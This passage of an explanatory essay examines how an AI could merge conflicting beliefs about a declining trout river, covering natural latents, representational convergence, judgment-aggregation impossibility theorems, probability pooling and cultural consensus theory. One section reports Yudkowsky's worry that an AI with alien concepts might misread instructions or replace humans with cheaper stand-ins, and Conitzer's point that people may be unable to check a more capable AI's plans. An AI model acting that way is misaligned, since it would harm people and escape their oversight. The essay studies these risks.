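If 700 of the first 1,000 tosses come up heads, Alice will expect about 700 heads in the second batch, and fewer than 660 or more than 740 would surprise her. So she can learn a lot about the second batch from the first. But if she had known from the start that the bias was 0.7, she would have learned nothing more about the second batch from the first, because all the information the batches share is about the bias.

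The second condition, redundancy, is that each part of the data is enough to recover the latent variable:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Here f₁ and f₂ are the calculations that turn each batch into an estimate. From 700 heads in the first batch, Alice would estimate the bias at 0.70, give or take about 0.03. The second batch alone would give her nearly the same figure, so the condition holds only approximately, which the theorem allows. The condition would fail badly if each batch were a single toss, so it matters how Alice divides the data.

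Suppose Bob makes the same predictions about the tosses but has no concept of bias. He thinks there is a lump of lead inside the coin, and his latent variable records how far the lump lies from the centre and the year someone put it there. The two batches are also independent given his variable. The theorem guarantees that Alice's bias is a function of Bob's variable, so anyone who knew Bob's value could work out hers. Each batch reveals the bias, and in Bob's model only the lump connects the batches, so his variable must determine the bias.

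The guarantee holds for every latent variable Bob might use that makes the batches independent. Alice can have such a guarantee only if her own variable is natural. To see why, suppose Bob's variable is a complete record of the first batch. This makes the batches independent, because someone who has the record can learn nothing more about the first batch from the second. Alice's variable can then be a function of Bob's only if she can calculate it from the first batch alone. Bob could equally have recorded the second batch, so she must be able to calculate it from that one alone too.

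Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for a cruder quantity, whether most of the tosses in the first batch were heads. Someone who knows only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this on average, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair toss. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most twice as much uncertainty, about 0.12 bits.

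Bob's variable can be translated into Alice's because it determines hers, but Alice can't work out from the bias when someone put the lead in. If both variables are natural, each determines the other.

Apart from coin tossing, the best example is temperature. Any fairly large part of a gas in equilibrium is enough to determine the temperature of the whole, and given that temperature, the detailed states of distant parts are roughly independent. Something similar should be true of a well-mixed pool in the river, so "water temperature" is a good candidate for a shared term. "Recovered" is a much worse candidate, because no two parts of the river are each enough to determine what someone means by it.

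Some data have no useful natural latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that even where one exists, the two agents must still find out which of their words refer to it. The theorem also doesn't limit the length of the translation, which might be too long for anyone to write down and so of little use to a designer.

### When the predictions differ

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Suppose instead that Bob is so sure the coin is fair that no run of heads would change his mind. After 700 heads in the first batch, Alice expects about 700 in the second and Bob expects about 500. Bob's model needs no latent variable, because the two batches are independent under it. The coin's bias in Alice's model can't be a function of a latent variable that Bob's model doesn't have, so the guarantee fails.

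People on the river are often in this position. A farmer who is certain that cormorants explain all the dead fish has no use for a variable linking warm pools to dead young trout. The theorem covers representational mismatch without divergence, as with the early sun-centred and earth-centred astronomers, but the disputes that a consensus model has to settle usually involve both.

However, the assumption only requires Alice and Bob to agree about the two chosen sets of observations. The anglers, the farmers and the biologist might all expect the same thermometer readings in two parts of a pool but disagree about how those temperatures affect trout. They could then translate each other's talk of temperature and state their disagreement in common terms. But they wouldn't be guaranteed a translation for their proposed causes of the decline, because those causes are tied to observations they predict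 differently.

They must also agree on how to divide the data into parts. Davidson thought that disagreement needs a foundation of agreement, and two explicit assumptions in the proof provide that foundation here.

### Do machines arrive at the same concepts?

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, AI systems trained separately should represent things in similar ways. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that AI models converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. A representation here is the list of numbers a model computes for an input, and two inputs count as similar for that model if their lists are close together.

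*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence, including convergence with the human brain, "already overwhelming", but sees no consensus on what the representations are converging to. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the hypothesis to make a prediction about brains. If models come closer to the structure of reality as they become larger and more competent, and brains share that structure, then models should also become more like brains.

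Some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two errors that grow with model size. Unrelated lists of numbers can look more similar by chance when they are longer. Models with more layers also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match.

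To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues took 1,024 pictures with captions, gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and measured how similar the models' representations were. They shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, measured again many times, and counted only the similarity that exceeded what the shuffled data produced. Across 204 pairs of models, this correction reduced the correlation between a standard measure of overall similarity and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45.

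Another measure held up much better. It takes the ten pictures that a vision model places nearest to a given picture, and counts how many of their captions are among the ten that a language model places nearest to that picture's caption. Unrelated models would share about 1% of these neighbours. After the correction, this measure's correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed about which things are neighbours, but not about the distances between them. (The correlation shows how steadily agreement rises with ability, which is different from how much agreement there is.)

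Gröger and colleagues concluded that only local relationships converge. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this confuses scale with sensitivity to distance, because the local measure ignored exact distances while the overall measures depended on them. The paper introduces an overall measure that also ignores exact distances. For each model, it connects all the items using the shortest possible links and no loops, then counts how many links two models share. This agreement also survived the correction and generally grew with the models' capacity. When shared links also had to have similar lengths, agreement weakened both locally and overall, and the upward trend flattened as the requirement became stricter.

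If two models place the same concepts near each other, their vocabularies should be easier to match, even if the distances differ. But the distances sometimes matter. Two models could both place stocked trout closest to wild trout, yet differ in whether they separate them enough to count as two kinds of fish, and the meaning of "recovered" depends on that.

Gröger and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes the models' convergence partly to shared training data. Models that learn from the same human pictures and captions may be converging on human habits of description more than on the structure of the world. Either would help an AI share people's concepts, but only convergence on the world's structure would be evidence that the concepts are sound. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the reported alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations, and that convergence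 wouldn't establish a single underlying reality anyway. The shuffling test answers much of the first objection, at least for the measures that survive it, but not the second.

For the river AI, the largest gap in the evidence concerns models that predict the effects of actions, which it needs in order to choose between irrigation and stocking. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have studied convergence in vision and language, but that its extension to such models "remains largely unexplored".

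### Concepts that may not carry over

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the dangers of AI, has called AI systems' thinking "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth traces most of their disagreements to this claim. If human concepts have no faithful translation into an AI's internal ontology, the AI can't reliably follow instructions, because it can't represent what they mean. An AI that cared about keeping humans around would care about its own concept of "humans", and might replace people with something that fits the concept equally well but needs fewer resources. Even if a translation exists, it might be too long for anyone to instil precisely enough. Wentworth thinks there is perhaps a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right.

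Yudkowsky's own comment on the post is milder. He expects an AI's ontology to overlap noticeably with the human one where the task is purely to predict the natural world, and he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in it. He expects more mismatch in concepts about what one can do with things, and the most in concepts that depend on how a mind works. For example, a machine that has nothing like effort may have no concept of "easy to understand".

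Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, replies that to predict people, an AI will need the concepts they use to describe themselves, because those descriptions affect what they do. That is a good reason to expect an AI to *have* such concepts, but it could use them to forecast what the anglers will say and still use different concepts to plan.

A consensus model of facts would rely heavily on the concepts Yudkowsky thinks are most likely to match, such as temperature and flow. It would also need concepts about actions, where he expects more trouble and researchers have looked least for convergence.

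In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer raises a problem that would remain even if every human concept translated perfectly. A superintelligent AI would probably have options that people could never have imagined, and human concepts might fit those options badly. Nobody can give a direct example of such an option, so Conitzer supposes that ants had somehow aligned humans with ants' interests, as ants conceive of them.

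The humans in the first story build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never study disease, and they don't know what to do when one kills many of the ants. In another story, humans who get satisfaction from killing anteaters start to farm them, which the ants could neither foresee nor understand. In another, humans may take only actions that ants can recognise, so they steer infected ants away from the colony but can't make an antifungal drug. In the last story, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because ants that understood physics would no longer be the same creatures.

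The humans in these stories understand bridges, food and predators, so the ants' concepts translate into human ones, but the human concept of infection doesn't translate into the ants' concepts. The natural latents theorem permits this asymmetry, just as Alice can't recover everything in Bob's variable. A consensus among the ants wouldn't help, because merging the models of all the ants in the colony would not produce the idea of a fungus.

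Davidson denied that anyone could recognise concepts beyond all translation, which might seem to rule this out. The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected that people with the permanent mental age of a nine-year-old can't grasp some truths that others can, and that all of humanity might be similarly limited. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, finds this objection unconvincing as Nagel states it and offers a different example. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign and asks why. The players explain that checkmate was possible in four moves, but the child can't follow the explanation, even though it uses only kings, moves and other concepts the child already has.

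So even if Davidson is right about concepts, people could still be unable to follow a more capable mind. An AI might explain its plan for the river using only terms from the consensus model, but in an argument too long or intricate for anyone there to check.

Conitzer considers several reasons why the analogy with ants might not hold. AI might never get that far ahead of people, or people might keep extending their understanding through language, culture and help from AI. Conitzer finds the latter more plausible than the idea that human intelligence is already near a ceiling, but takes it as a sign of limits that people still lack an intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. Unlike ants, which can't learn about infection, people can at least learn new concepts, as Kuhn did with Aristotle's. An angler who has never heard of dissolved oxygen can learn in an afternoon that warm water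 holds less of it, and the consensus model can then include a term that none of the anglers used before.

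## What happens when models are merged by a fair rule?

Once the anglers, the farmers and the biologist have matched their terms, someone still has to merge their beliefs. Voting on each belief in turn, which seems fair, can produce a model that contradicts itself even if each person's beliefs are consistent.

In *Ontology merging as social choice*, Porello and Endriss (2014) treat merging ontologies as a kind of election. Each person submits a list of statements, including general definitions and facts about particular things, and an aggregation rule returns one list for the group. They assume everyone already uses the same vocabulary. Their rules only select from existing statements and never construct new concepts.

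Their main example has three people, one object and four concepts. Suppose the object is the river and the concepts are "contains a certain chemical", "holds fish sensitive to that chemical", "endangered" and "safe". Everyone accepts that a river is endangered if and only if it contains the chemical and holds sensitive fish, and that a safe river is not endangered.

The biologist thinks the chemical is in the water and the fish are sensitive to it, and so calls the river endangered. A farmer who has sprayed the chemical on nearby fields agrees that it is in the water, but thinks the fish can tolerate it and calls the river safe. An angler thinks the fish are sensitive to the chemical but that it never reached the river, and also calls the river safe.

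| | Contains the chemical | Holds sensitive fish | Endangered | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologist | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Farmer | yes | no | no | yes |
| Angler | no | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no | yes |

The majority view is inconsistent even though each person's view is consistent. The majority view is that the river contains the chemical, holds sensitive fish and is safe, but everyone defines a river with both the chemical and sensitive fish as endangered.

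Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a more extreme case from a workplace. Three workers are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims, so every claim has majority support, but all three workers oppose the purchase.

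Majority voting can't produce a contradiction between only two statements, because any two majorities share at least one member, who would have to hold both. Three majorities may have no member in common, so three statements that each win a majority can contradict each other. Porello and Endriss, building on earlier work, show that when people agree on the definitions, majority voting is certain to be consistent only if every contradictory set of statements includes one or two that are contradictory on their own. A model in which one thing depends jointly on two others will usually not meet this condition, and most useful models of a river include such a dependence.

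### Two impossibility theorems

Perhaps a better rule than majority voting would avoid the problem. To find out, researchers write down what they would want from a fair rule and check whether any rule can provide it. The conditions that matter most here are these:

| Condition | What it requires of the merged list |
|---|---|
| Anonymity | The list stays the same if people swap their submissions |
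| Neutrality | If exactly the same people submit two statements, both are in or both are out |
| Independence | Whether a statement is in depends only on who submitted that statement |
| Unanimity on what can be inferred | Anything that follows from every person's list also follows from the merged list |
| Groundedness | The list contains nothing that nobody submitted |
| Exhaustiveness | Nobody could add another submitted statement without causing a contradiction |

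Exhaustiveness makes sense because someone who never mentions cormorants has not denied that they matter.

List and Pettit proved the first general theorem about merging yes-or-no judgments. They required a rule that works for any combination of rational individual judgments, ignores who holds which judgment, and treats every statement the same way, so that the group's judgment on a statement depends only on individual judgments about it. They also required the group to be consistent, accept whatever follows from its judgments, and take a side on every statement. No rule can meet all these conditions if the group must judge two separate statements, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim.

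The example of the three people on the river shows why. Two of them think that the river contains the chemical, two think that it holds sensitive fish, and two think that these are not both true. If the rule treats all people alike and all statements alike, only the number of supporters can matter, so the group must accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, it has rejected "not both" and must therefore accept "both", which implies that the river contains the chemical, a statement it has rejected. The same argument works for larger groups with an odd number of people. In a group with an even number, "both" and "not both" can tie, and the rule must then accept the two together or accept neither.

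Porello and Endriss drop the requirement of consistency and instead require unanimity on what can be inferred. Their Proposition 4 shows that only two rules meet this condition while also being anonymous, neutral and independent. One is the union rule, which accepts whatever anyone believes. The other accepts every statement under consideration, even if nobody believes it, so adding groundedness rules it out. In the river example, the union rule would produce a list that describes the river as both endangered and safe.

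The proof relies on synonyms. Suppose everyone agrees that "polluted", "tainted" and "contaminated" mean the same thing. The biologist lists the river as polluted, the farmer lists it as tainted and the angler lists it as contaminated. Everyone's list implies that the river is polluted, so the merged list must imply it too. But each statement has only one supporter, so a majority vote would drop all three. A rule that counts only supporters must therefore accept statements with a single supporter. If each person had used a different pair of the three words, every statement would have had two supporters, so the rule must also accept statements with two supporters. The general proof repeats this argument for every number of supporters, from one to the whole group.

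Removing synonyms in advance would not always prevent this, because people can also reach the same conclusion by different routes. Suppose the biologist lists warm water, the farmer lists cormorants and the angler lists a shortage of breeding adults, and all three accept that any of these would reduce fish numbers. If nobody has separately written down that fish numbers are falling, a majority vote drops all three causes and the conclusion with them.

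Insisting on consistency leads to the opposite extreme. Porello and Endriss also consider applying neutrality and independence to everything that follows from the merged list, and requiring the list to contain any submitted statement that follows from it. Under these conditions, the only consistent and anonymous rule is to accept just the statements that everyone submitted. In the river example, this rule keeps the shared definitions but no statements about the river itself.

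### When the answers are numbers

A consensus model would probably contain quantities as well as yes-or-no statements, and the quantities can also conflict. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives the example of three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two.

| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
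|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

Each expert's output and workforce figures multiply to give that expert's GDP figure. But multiplying the median output by the median workforce gives a GDP of 2,756 billion, while the median GDP is 2,900 billion. Averages are inconsistent too, since multiplying the average output by the average workforce gives 3,090 billion, which is not the average GDP. Dietrich and List prove that similar inconsistencies will arise under any rule that meets similar conditions, whenever the links between variables involve three or more at a time.

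People may also misreport their views to influence the result. If the nine farmers, who give cutting irrigation a 0.2 chance of working, all claim to believe 0, the average across the fifty people falls from 0.374 to 0.338, which is closer to what the farmers really think. The median stays at 0.4 whether or not the farmers misreport, but it would also stay at 0.4 whatever the biologist said. For linked variables, Dietrich and List show that no rule can simultaneously prevent manipulation, treat people and positions even-handedly, and always give consistent results.

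Large groups might avoid the contradictions without any special rule. If people judge independently, and each has less than a 50% chance of overestimating a variable and less than a 50% chance of underestimating it, the median judgment of each variable approaches the true value as the group grows. The true values are consistent with each other, so contradictions become rare. Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic. The forty anglers on the river have probably heard the same stories from each other, so their judgments wouldn't be independent.

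### Averaging probabilities

Letting people state probabilities avoids the contradictions in a more dependable way. The most familiar method is linear averaging, which gives a statement S the merged probability

P(S) = w₁P₁(S) + w₂P₂(S) + … + wₙPₙ(S)

where P₁(S) is the first person's probability, w₁ is that person's weight, and the weights add up to 1. (How to set weights by people's reliability is a separate problem.)

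Suppose the biologist, the farmer and the angler are certain of their views, so that each "yes" in the first table is a probability of 1 and each "no" is 0. With equal weights, the merged probabilities are ⅔ that the river contains the chemical, ⅔ that it holds sensitive fish, ⅓ that it is endangered and ⅔ that it is safe. These numbers are compatible, because two conditions can each have a two-in-three chance of holding but only a one-in-three chance of holding together. The contradiction returns only if someone counts every probability above one half as a "yes".

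*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) reports a classic theorem that only linear averaging meets two conditions when there are more than two possible states of the world. Each merged probability must depend only on people's probabilities for that same event, and the group must adopt any opinions its members all share. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* compares this with yes-or-no judgments, for which similar conditions allow only dictatorship, where one person's judgments always become the group's. *Consensus in Motion* (2025) likewise attributes the wider choice of rules to letting people express their judgments as probabilities.

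But linear averaging must use the same weights for every event, so it can't give the biologist more say about fish and the farmers more say about crops. If the weights varied, the merged probabilities might not add up properly.

Linear averaging also distorts people's beliefs about how events are related. Suppose an optimist gives a 0.9 chance to each of two events: the river's upper pool will stay cool in July (A), and the hatchery will deliver healthy fish (B). A pessimist gives each a 0.1 chance. Both think the events are independent, so the optimist's probability for both together is 0.81 and the pessimist's is 0.01. The averages are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.41 for both together. If A and B were independent in the merged model, the probability of both would be 0.25, so they are not independent in the merged model, even though both people think they are.

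In the merged model, learning that the pool stayed cool raises the chance of healthy hatchery fish from 0.5 to 0.82, even though both people think the two are unrelated. The increase makes some sense, because a cool pool is evidence that the optimist is the better forecaster. But if the AI cools the pool itself by releasing water, the cool pool is no longer evidence of who forecasts better. An AI that treated the merged model as a description of causes would wrongly expect the release to improve the hatchery's fish.

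Dietrich and List doubt that a merged model must keep every judgment of independence. Some of these judgments are accidental, and only those that reflect causal structure seem worth keeping. The judgment about the pool and the hatchery is worth keeping, because an AI that plans actions has to know which things affect which.

The main alternative is geometric averaging, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. It starts from complete states of the world, such as "cool pool, unhealthy fish". The merged probability of each state ω is

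P(ω) = c × P₁(ω)^w₁ × P₂(ω)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(ω)^wₙ

where c is whatever number makes the probabilities of all the states add up to 1. For the optimist and the pessimist, each of the four states comes out at 0.25, so A and B remain independent.

That success depends on there being only four states. Suppose the AI also asks whether the trout will recover. The two people disagree only about the case where the pool stays cool and the hatchery fish are healthy, in which the optimist gives recovery a 0.9 chance and the pessimist gives it 0.1. The geometric average then lowers the chance of a cool pool from 0.5 to 0.44, although neither person has changed their mind about the pool. It also makes A and B dependent again. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024) note in *Opinion Pooling* that no geometric rule preserves independence in every case unless one person has all the weight.

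They give a simpler example of the same sensitivity to categories. Two people each think there is a 0.5 chance of no rain, but disagree about whether rain would be heavy or light. If the categories are "rain" and "no rain", the geometric average for no rain is 0.5. If the categories are "heavy rain", "light rain" and "no rain", the average is slightly higher. Whoever chooses the categories can therefore change the merged forecast under geometric averaging, but not under linear averaging.

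In return, geometric averaging handles new evidence better. After a survey, the two people's beliefs that low water was killing the fish rose from 80% to about 92% and from 10% to about 25%. The linear average of their updated beliefs is 59%, but averaging first and then updating on the same survey gives 71%. The geometric average is 67% in either order. Dietrich and List point out that when the order matters, someone could influence the group by choosing when to reveal evidence.

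Elkin and Pettigrew are less troubled by this, because someone who expected the evidence has shown better judgment than someone who didn't, and arguably deserves more weight afterwards. Averaging before updating has the same effect as shifting the weights in this way. In the example, the person who began at 80% ends up with about 68% of the weight, which accounts for the 71%. This seems a reasonable defence of linear averaging if everyone averages before the evidence arrives.

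| | Linear averaging | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps agreement about a single event | Yes | Not always |
| Keeps complete agreement about everything | Yes | Yes |
| Merges each event separately | Yes | No |
| Gives the same result if people update before or after merging | Not always | Yes |
| Keeps events independent when everyone thinks they are | Rarely | Not always |

Both kinds of averaging can give too low a probability when people have different evidence. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a doctor who is 97% sure that a drug dose is right and learns that an equally good colleague is 96% sure. Any average would be below 97%, but the colleague's agreement should probably make the doctor more confident. For such cases, Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the probabilities without averaging them, which here gives more than 99% if both doctors started from even odds.

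This would go badly wrong on the river. Each of the forty anglers thinks stocking has a 0.6 chance of working. If the AI multiplied their odds as though each angler had separate evidence, it would put the odds of stocking working at about 11 million to one. The right rule depends on where people got their opinions, which a list of probabilities doesn't show.

### Ways out and what they cost

Each of these theorems shows that no rule can satisfy a particular set of conditions together. A designer can still get a consistent merged model by giving up one of the conditions. The theorems also count a rule as failing if it violates a condition for even one possible combination of opinions, so majority voting may still work well for a particular group.

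List and Pettit describe one situation in which majority voting gives consistent judgments. An odd number of people must be able to stand in a line so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The majority's judgments then all match those of the person in the middle, so they are consistent because that person is. The three people on the river can't line up like this. The biologist alone thinks the river is endangered, so she or he would have to stand at one end. If the farmer stood in the middle, the people on both sides would think the fish were sensitive, and the farmer wouldn't. If the angler stood in the middle, the people on both sides would accept the statement about the chemical, and the angler wouldn't.

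When a group can't line up, the designer might drop independence, so that the group's verdict on one statement can depend on its members' support for others. Porello and Endriss describe a rule that starts with the most popular statements and works down, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted. The result is consistent, grounded and exhaustive. In the river example, everyone accepts the definitions, so the rule accepts them first. "Contains the chemical", "holds sensitive fish" and "safe" then tie with two supporters each, but only two of them can be accepted together. If "safe" is considered last, the group concludes that the river is endangered. Otherwise it concludes that the river is safe. So the group's answer to the most important question depends on how ties are broken. Ties would be less common in a bigger group, but people could still try to change the answer to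 one question by misreporting their views on another.

In a more principled version, the group first votes on whether the chemical is present and whether the fish are sensitive, then deduces the conclusion from those premises. It concludes that the river is endangered, even though two of its three members disagree. In List and Pettit's workplace example, workers using this method would buy the safety device even though every one of them is against it.

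It also requires someone to decide which statements are premises, and people may disagree about that. The farmer might take it as a premise that the river is safe, because the fish have looked healthy for years, and conclude that the fish must tolerate the chemical. Porello and Endriss observe that ontologies already separate definitions from facts about particular things, which gives a natural starting point for choosing premises. That doesn't help here, because everyone accepts the definitions and disagrees only about the facts.

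*Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2017) extends the premise-based approach to probabilities. Applied to the pool and the hatchery, the approach would average the two forecasts for each event, giving 0.5 for each, and then use the agreed independence to derive 0.25 for both together. This seems the most promising option for a planning AI, because it keeps the causal structure that people agree on. But it works only where they agree on that structure, and the anglers, the farmers and the biologist disagree about it.

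Another approach is to choose the consistent set of beliefs nearest to what people submitted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, researchers studying group judgments borrowed such procedures from work on belief merging, which combines conflicting sources of information. *Logic Based Merging* (Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2011) shows how much the result can depend on how "nearest" is defined.

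In their example, four co-owners of a block of flats consider building a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park. Building two or more would raise the rent. Two owners want all three and don't mind the rent, another wants nothing built and no increase, and the last wants the court and the car park without an increase. If "nearest" means the smallest total disagreement, they build everything and the rent rises. If it means keeping the result as close as possible to what the worst-served owners want, they build only the court or only the car park, and the rent stays the same. Looking after the worst-served owner is sensible for a building but harder to justify in a model of facts, since a person's distance from the group's view has no bearing on whether that view is true.

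How the AI treats omissions matters just as much. If it counts every difference between a person's row in the first table and the merged row, the nearest consistent answers are the farmer's and the angler's, with five differences each, compared with six for the biologist's. In both, the river is safe. But Porello and Endriss think an omission shouldn't count as a denial, so they count only the statements that someone submitted and the merged list leaves out. The nearest list is then the biologist's, in which the river is endangered. It leaves out only two statements, the farmer's and the angler's "safe", while each of the other lists leaves out three.

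Finally, the group could leave some questions open. List and Pettit show that a group deciding k questions will never contradict itself if it accepts only statements supported by more than (k − 1)/k of its members. With three questions, 34 of the fifty people on the river must agree, so the forty anglers could settle all three by themselves. With ten questions, 46 must agree, so the anglers would need six other people. A detailed model of a river would involve hundreds of questions, and the group could then accept only statements that all fifty people support.

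The equivalent for probabilities is to keep a range, or a set of people's probabilities, instead of one number. Elkin and Pettigrew find that one rule of this kind meets every condition on their list, which neither linear nor geometric averaging can do. For instance, if the AI keeps both the optimist's and the pessimist's forecasts, the pool and the hatchery stay independent in each.

But the AI may then be unable to choose. Depending on whose model of the river it uses, cutting irrigation is worth between 0 and 70 points and stocking between 0 and 50. Both options have a worst case of 0, so a cautious AI couldn't choose between them by comparing worst cases. Comparing best cases would favour cutting irrigation, but nothing in anyone's model of the river justifies judging plans that way.

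## Can a shared model be estimated from people's answers?

The AI on the river has no obvious way to choose the weights for a weighted average. It can't grade people's answers to see who knows most, because it is still trying to find the right answers. Anthropologists have the same difficulty when they interview people about a subject that they themselves don't understand. Some infer an answer key from patterns of agreement, a method called cultural consensus theory.

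In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) reason that people who know a subject give more similar answers than people who guess. For example, tennis players will agree about tennis more often than people who have never played. They also cite an anthropologist who led Aguaruna people through gardens and asked them to name each manioc plant. Those who agreed most with other people also gave the most consistent answers when he repeated the test, which suggests that they knew more about manioc.

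The calculation depends on three assumptions:

- Each question has one correct answer, which is the same for everyone in the group.
- People answer independently, so two people who agree either know the answer or are lucky.
- The questions cover one topic and are equally difficult, so each person has a fixed chance of knowing any of the answers.

That fixed chance is the person's competence, D. The third assumption doesn't fully hold on the river, where a farmer may know a lot about pumps and little about trout, so the AI would need a separate list of questions for each topic.

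### Working out who knows

Someone who doesn't know the answer to a yes-or-no question still has a 50% chance of guessing it. A person with a competence of 0.4 therefore gets about 70% of the answers right, 40% from knowledge and another 30% from luck.

Two people both know an answer with probability D₁D₂, and then they always match. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they match half the time. Their match rate M is therefore

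M = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/2

which rearranges to

D₁D₂ = 2M − 1

Two people's answers give only one equation for two unknown competences, but adding a third person gives three equations for three unknowns. Suppose the biologist, a farmer and an angler answer a long list of questions about the river. The biologist matches each of the others on 68% of them, and the farmer and the angler match each other on 58%. The products of each pair's competences are then 0.36, 0.36 and 0.16. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives 0.81, which is the square of the biologist's competence. So the biologist's competence is 0.9, and the farmer's and the angler's are 0.4 each.

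The AI can now weigh their answers. Suppose the biologist says that warm water kills young trout, and the farmer and the angler say that it doesn't. The biologist has a 0.95 chance of being right on any question, and the others have a 0.7 chance each. If "yes" is correct, the probability of this pattern of answers is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0855. If "no" is correct, it is 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0245. If the two answers were equally likely to begin with, the probability of "yes" is

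0.0855 / (0.0855 + 0.0245) ≈ 0.78

A majority vote would have chosen "no". Nobody had to tell the AI that the biologist was an expert.

Fifty people form 1,225 pairs, so there are far more equations than unknowns, and no set of competences will satisfy them all exactly. A computer finds the set that fits best. Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. They estimated each student's competence from agreement alone, then marked the tests. The estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with the students' actual scores, and the inferred answers were right for 39 of the 40 questions.

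They then kept only four of the students, two who had done well and two who had done badly. The method still got 37 answers right. It gave more than 99% confidence to 28 answers, all of them correct, and its three mistakes were on questions where the students had split two against two.

### How many people it takes

The theory also gives the number of people needed, which depends on how much they know on average and how sure the researcher wants to be. These are some of the figures that Romney and colleagues calculated for yes-or-no questions:

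| Average competence | Confidence wanted in each answer | Share of questions to settle | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 99% | 95% | 9 |
| 0.7 | 99.9% | 99% | 16 |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 99% | 12 |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 95% | 29 |

Small samples are enough because independent people rarely agree by luck. With a competence of 0.7, each person is right 85% of the time, so each vote in an answer's lead multiplies the odds that it is correct by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. A lead of three votes gives odds of about 180 to one. With nine such people, the correct answer leads by at least three votes on about 97% of questions.

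Interviewing all forty anglers may provide little more information than interviewing four, because their opinions probably aren't independent.

### Is there a single answer key?

Researchers can check whether the answers look as if they came from one answer key. If they did, a single number per person should account for all the agreement between pairs of people, apart from chance. Factor analysis finds the pattern that accounts for most of the agreement, then the pattern that accounts for most of what is left, and so on. The first pattern should be several times as strong as the second, and everybody should have a positive score on it. For the students' general knowledge, the first pattern was about five times as strong.

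Romney and colleagues applied this check to interviews in urban Guatemala, where people sorted 27 diseases in two ways. For one of these, 24 people separated contagious diseases from non-contagious ones. The first pattern accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%. Average competence was 0.82, and the method classified every disease with more than 99.99% confidence.

The other task was to say which diseases needed "hot" medicines and which needed "cold" ones, a distinction that many writers had treated as a shared belief in Latin America. Here the first two patterns accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people had negative scores on the first. The researchers then analyzed the 12 people with positive scores separately, in case they had their own key as a group, but still found no single pattern. They concluded that these people had no coherent shared beliefs about hot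 and cold medicines, although averaging the answers would have produced a list of hot and cold diseases anyway.

Statisticians have since extended the theory to allow several answer keys. These versions group people by how they answer, and estimate a key for each group and each person's competence in it. Other extensions allow for people who tend to say "yes" when unsure, or for answers on a scale.

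In the river example, such a model might estimate one answer key for the anglers and another for the farmers. That would reduce fifty models to a handful, but the AI would still have to choose among them. The method also couldn't estimate a key for the biologist alone, because it infers knowledge from agreement and needs at least three people.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Combining the 41 students' answers gave the wrong result on only one question, whether an actor named Burton played Spartacus in the film. He didn't, but most of the students thought he did. Romney and colleagues say they can never guard against such errors completely.

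The main objection to using the method to find facts is that competence measures agreement with other people, so an error that most people share looks like knowledge. Suppose the AI asks the forty anglers and the biologist 40 yes-or-no questions. The anglers all give the same answers, 30 right and ten wrong, and the biologist gets all 40 right. Each pair of anglers matches every time, so the anglers have a competence of 1. The biologist matches each angler on 75% of the questions, so the biologist, who knows the most, has a competence of 0.5.

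The check for a single answer key doesn't help, because these figures fit the theory perfectly. Two anglers' competences multiply to 1, and an angler's and the biologist's multiply to 0.5, consistent with the match rates. The data would look the same if the anglers were right about everything and the biologist were guessing half the time.

For an anthropologist this may not be a problem. Someone who wants to know which diseases people in a Guatemalan town consider contagious is looking for the shared belief, whether or not a doctor would agree with it. The problem arises when someone reads an answer key for the anglers' beliefs as an answer key for the river. (Whether people with more competence ought to have more influence is a further question.)

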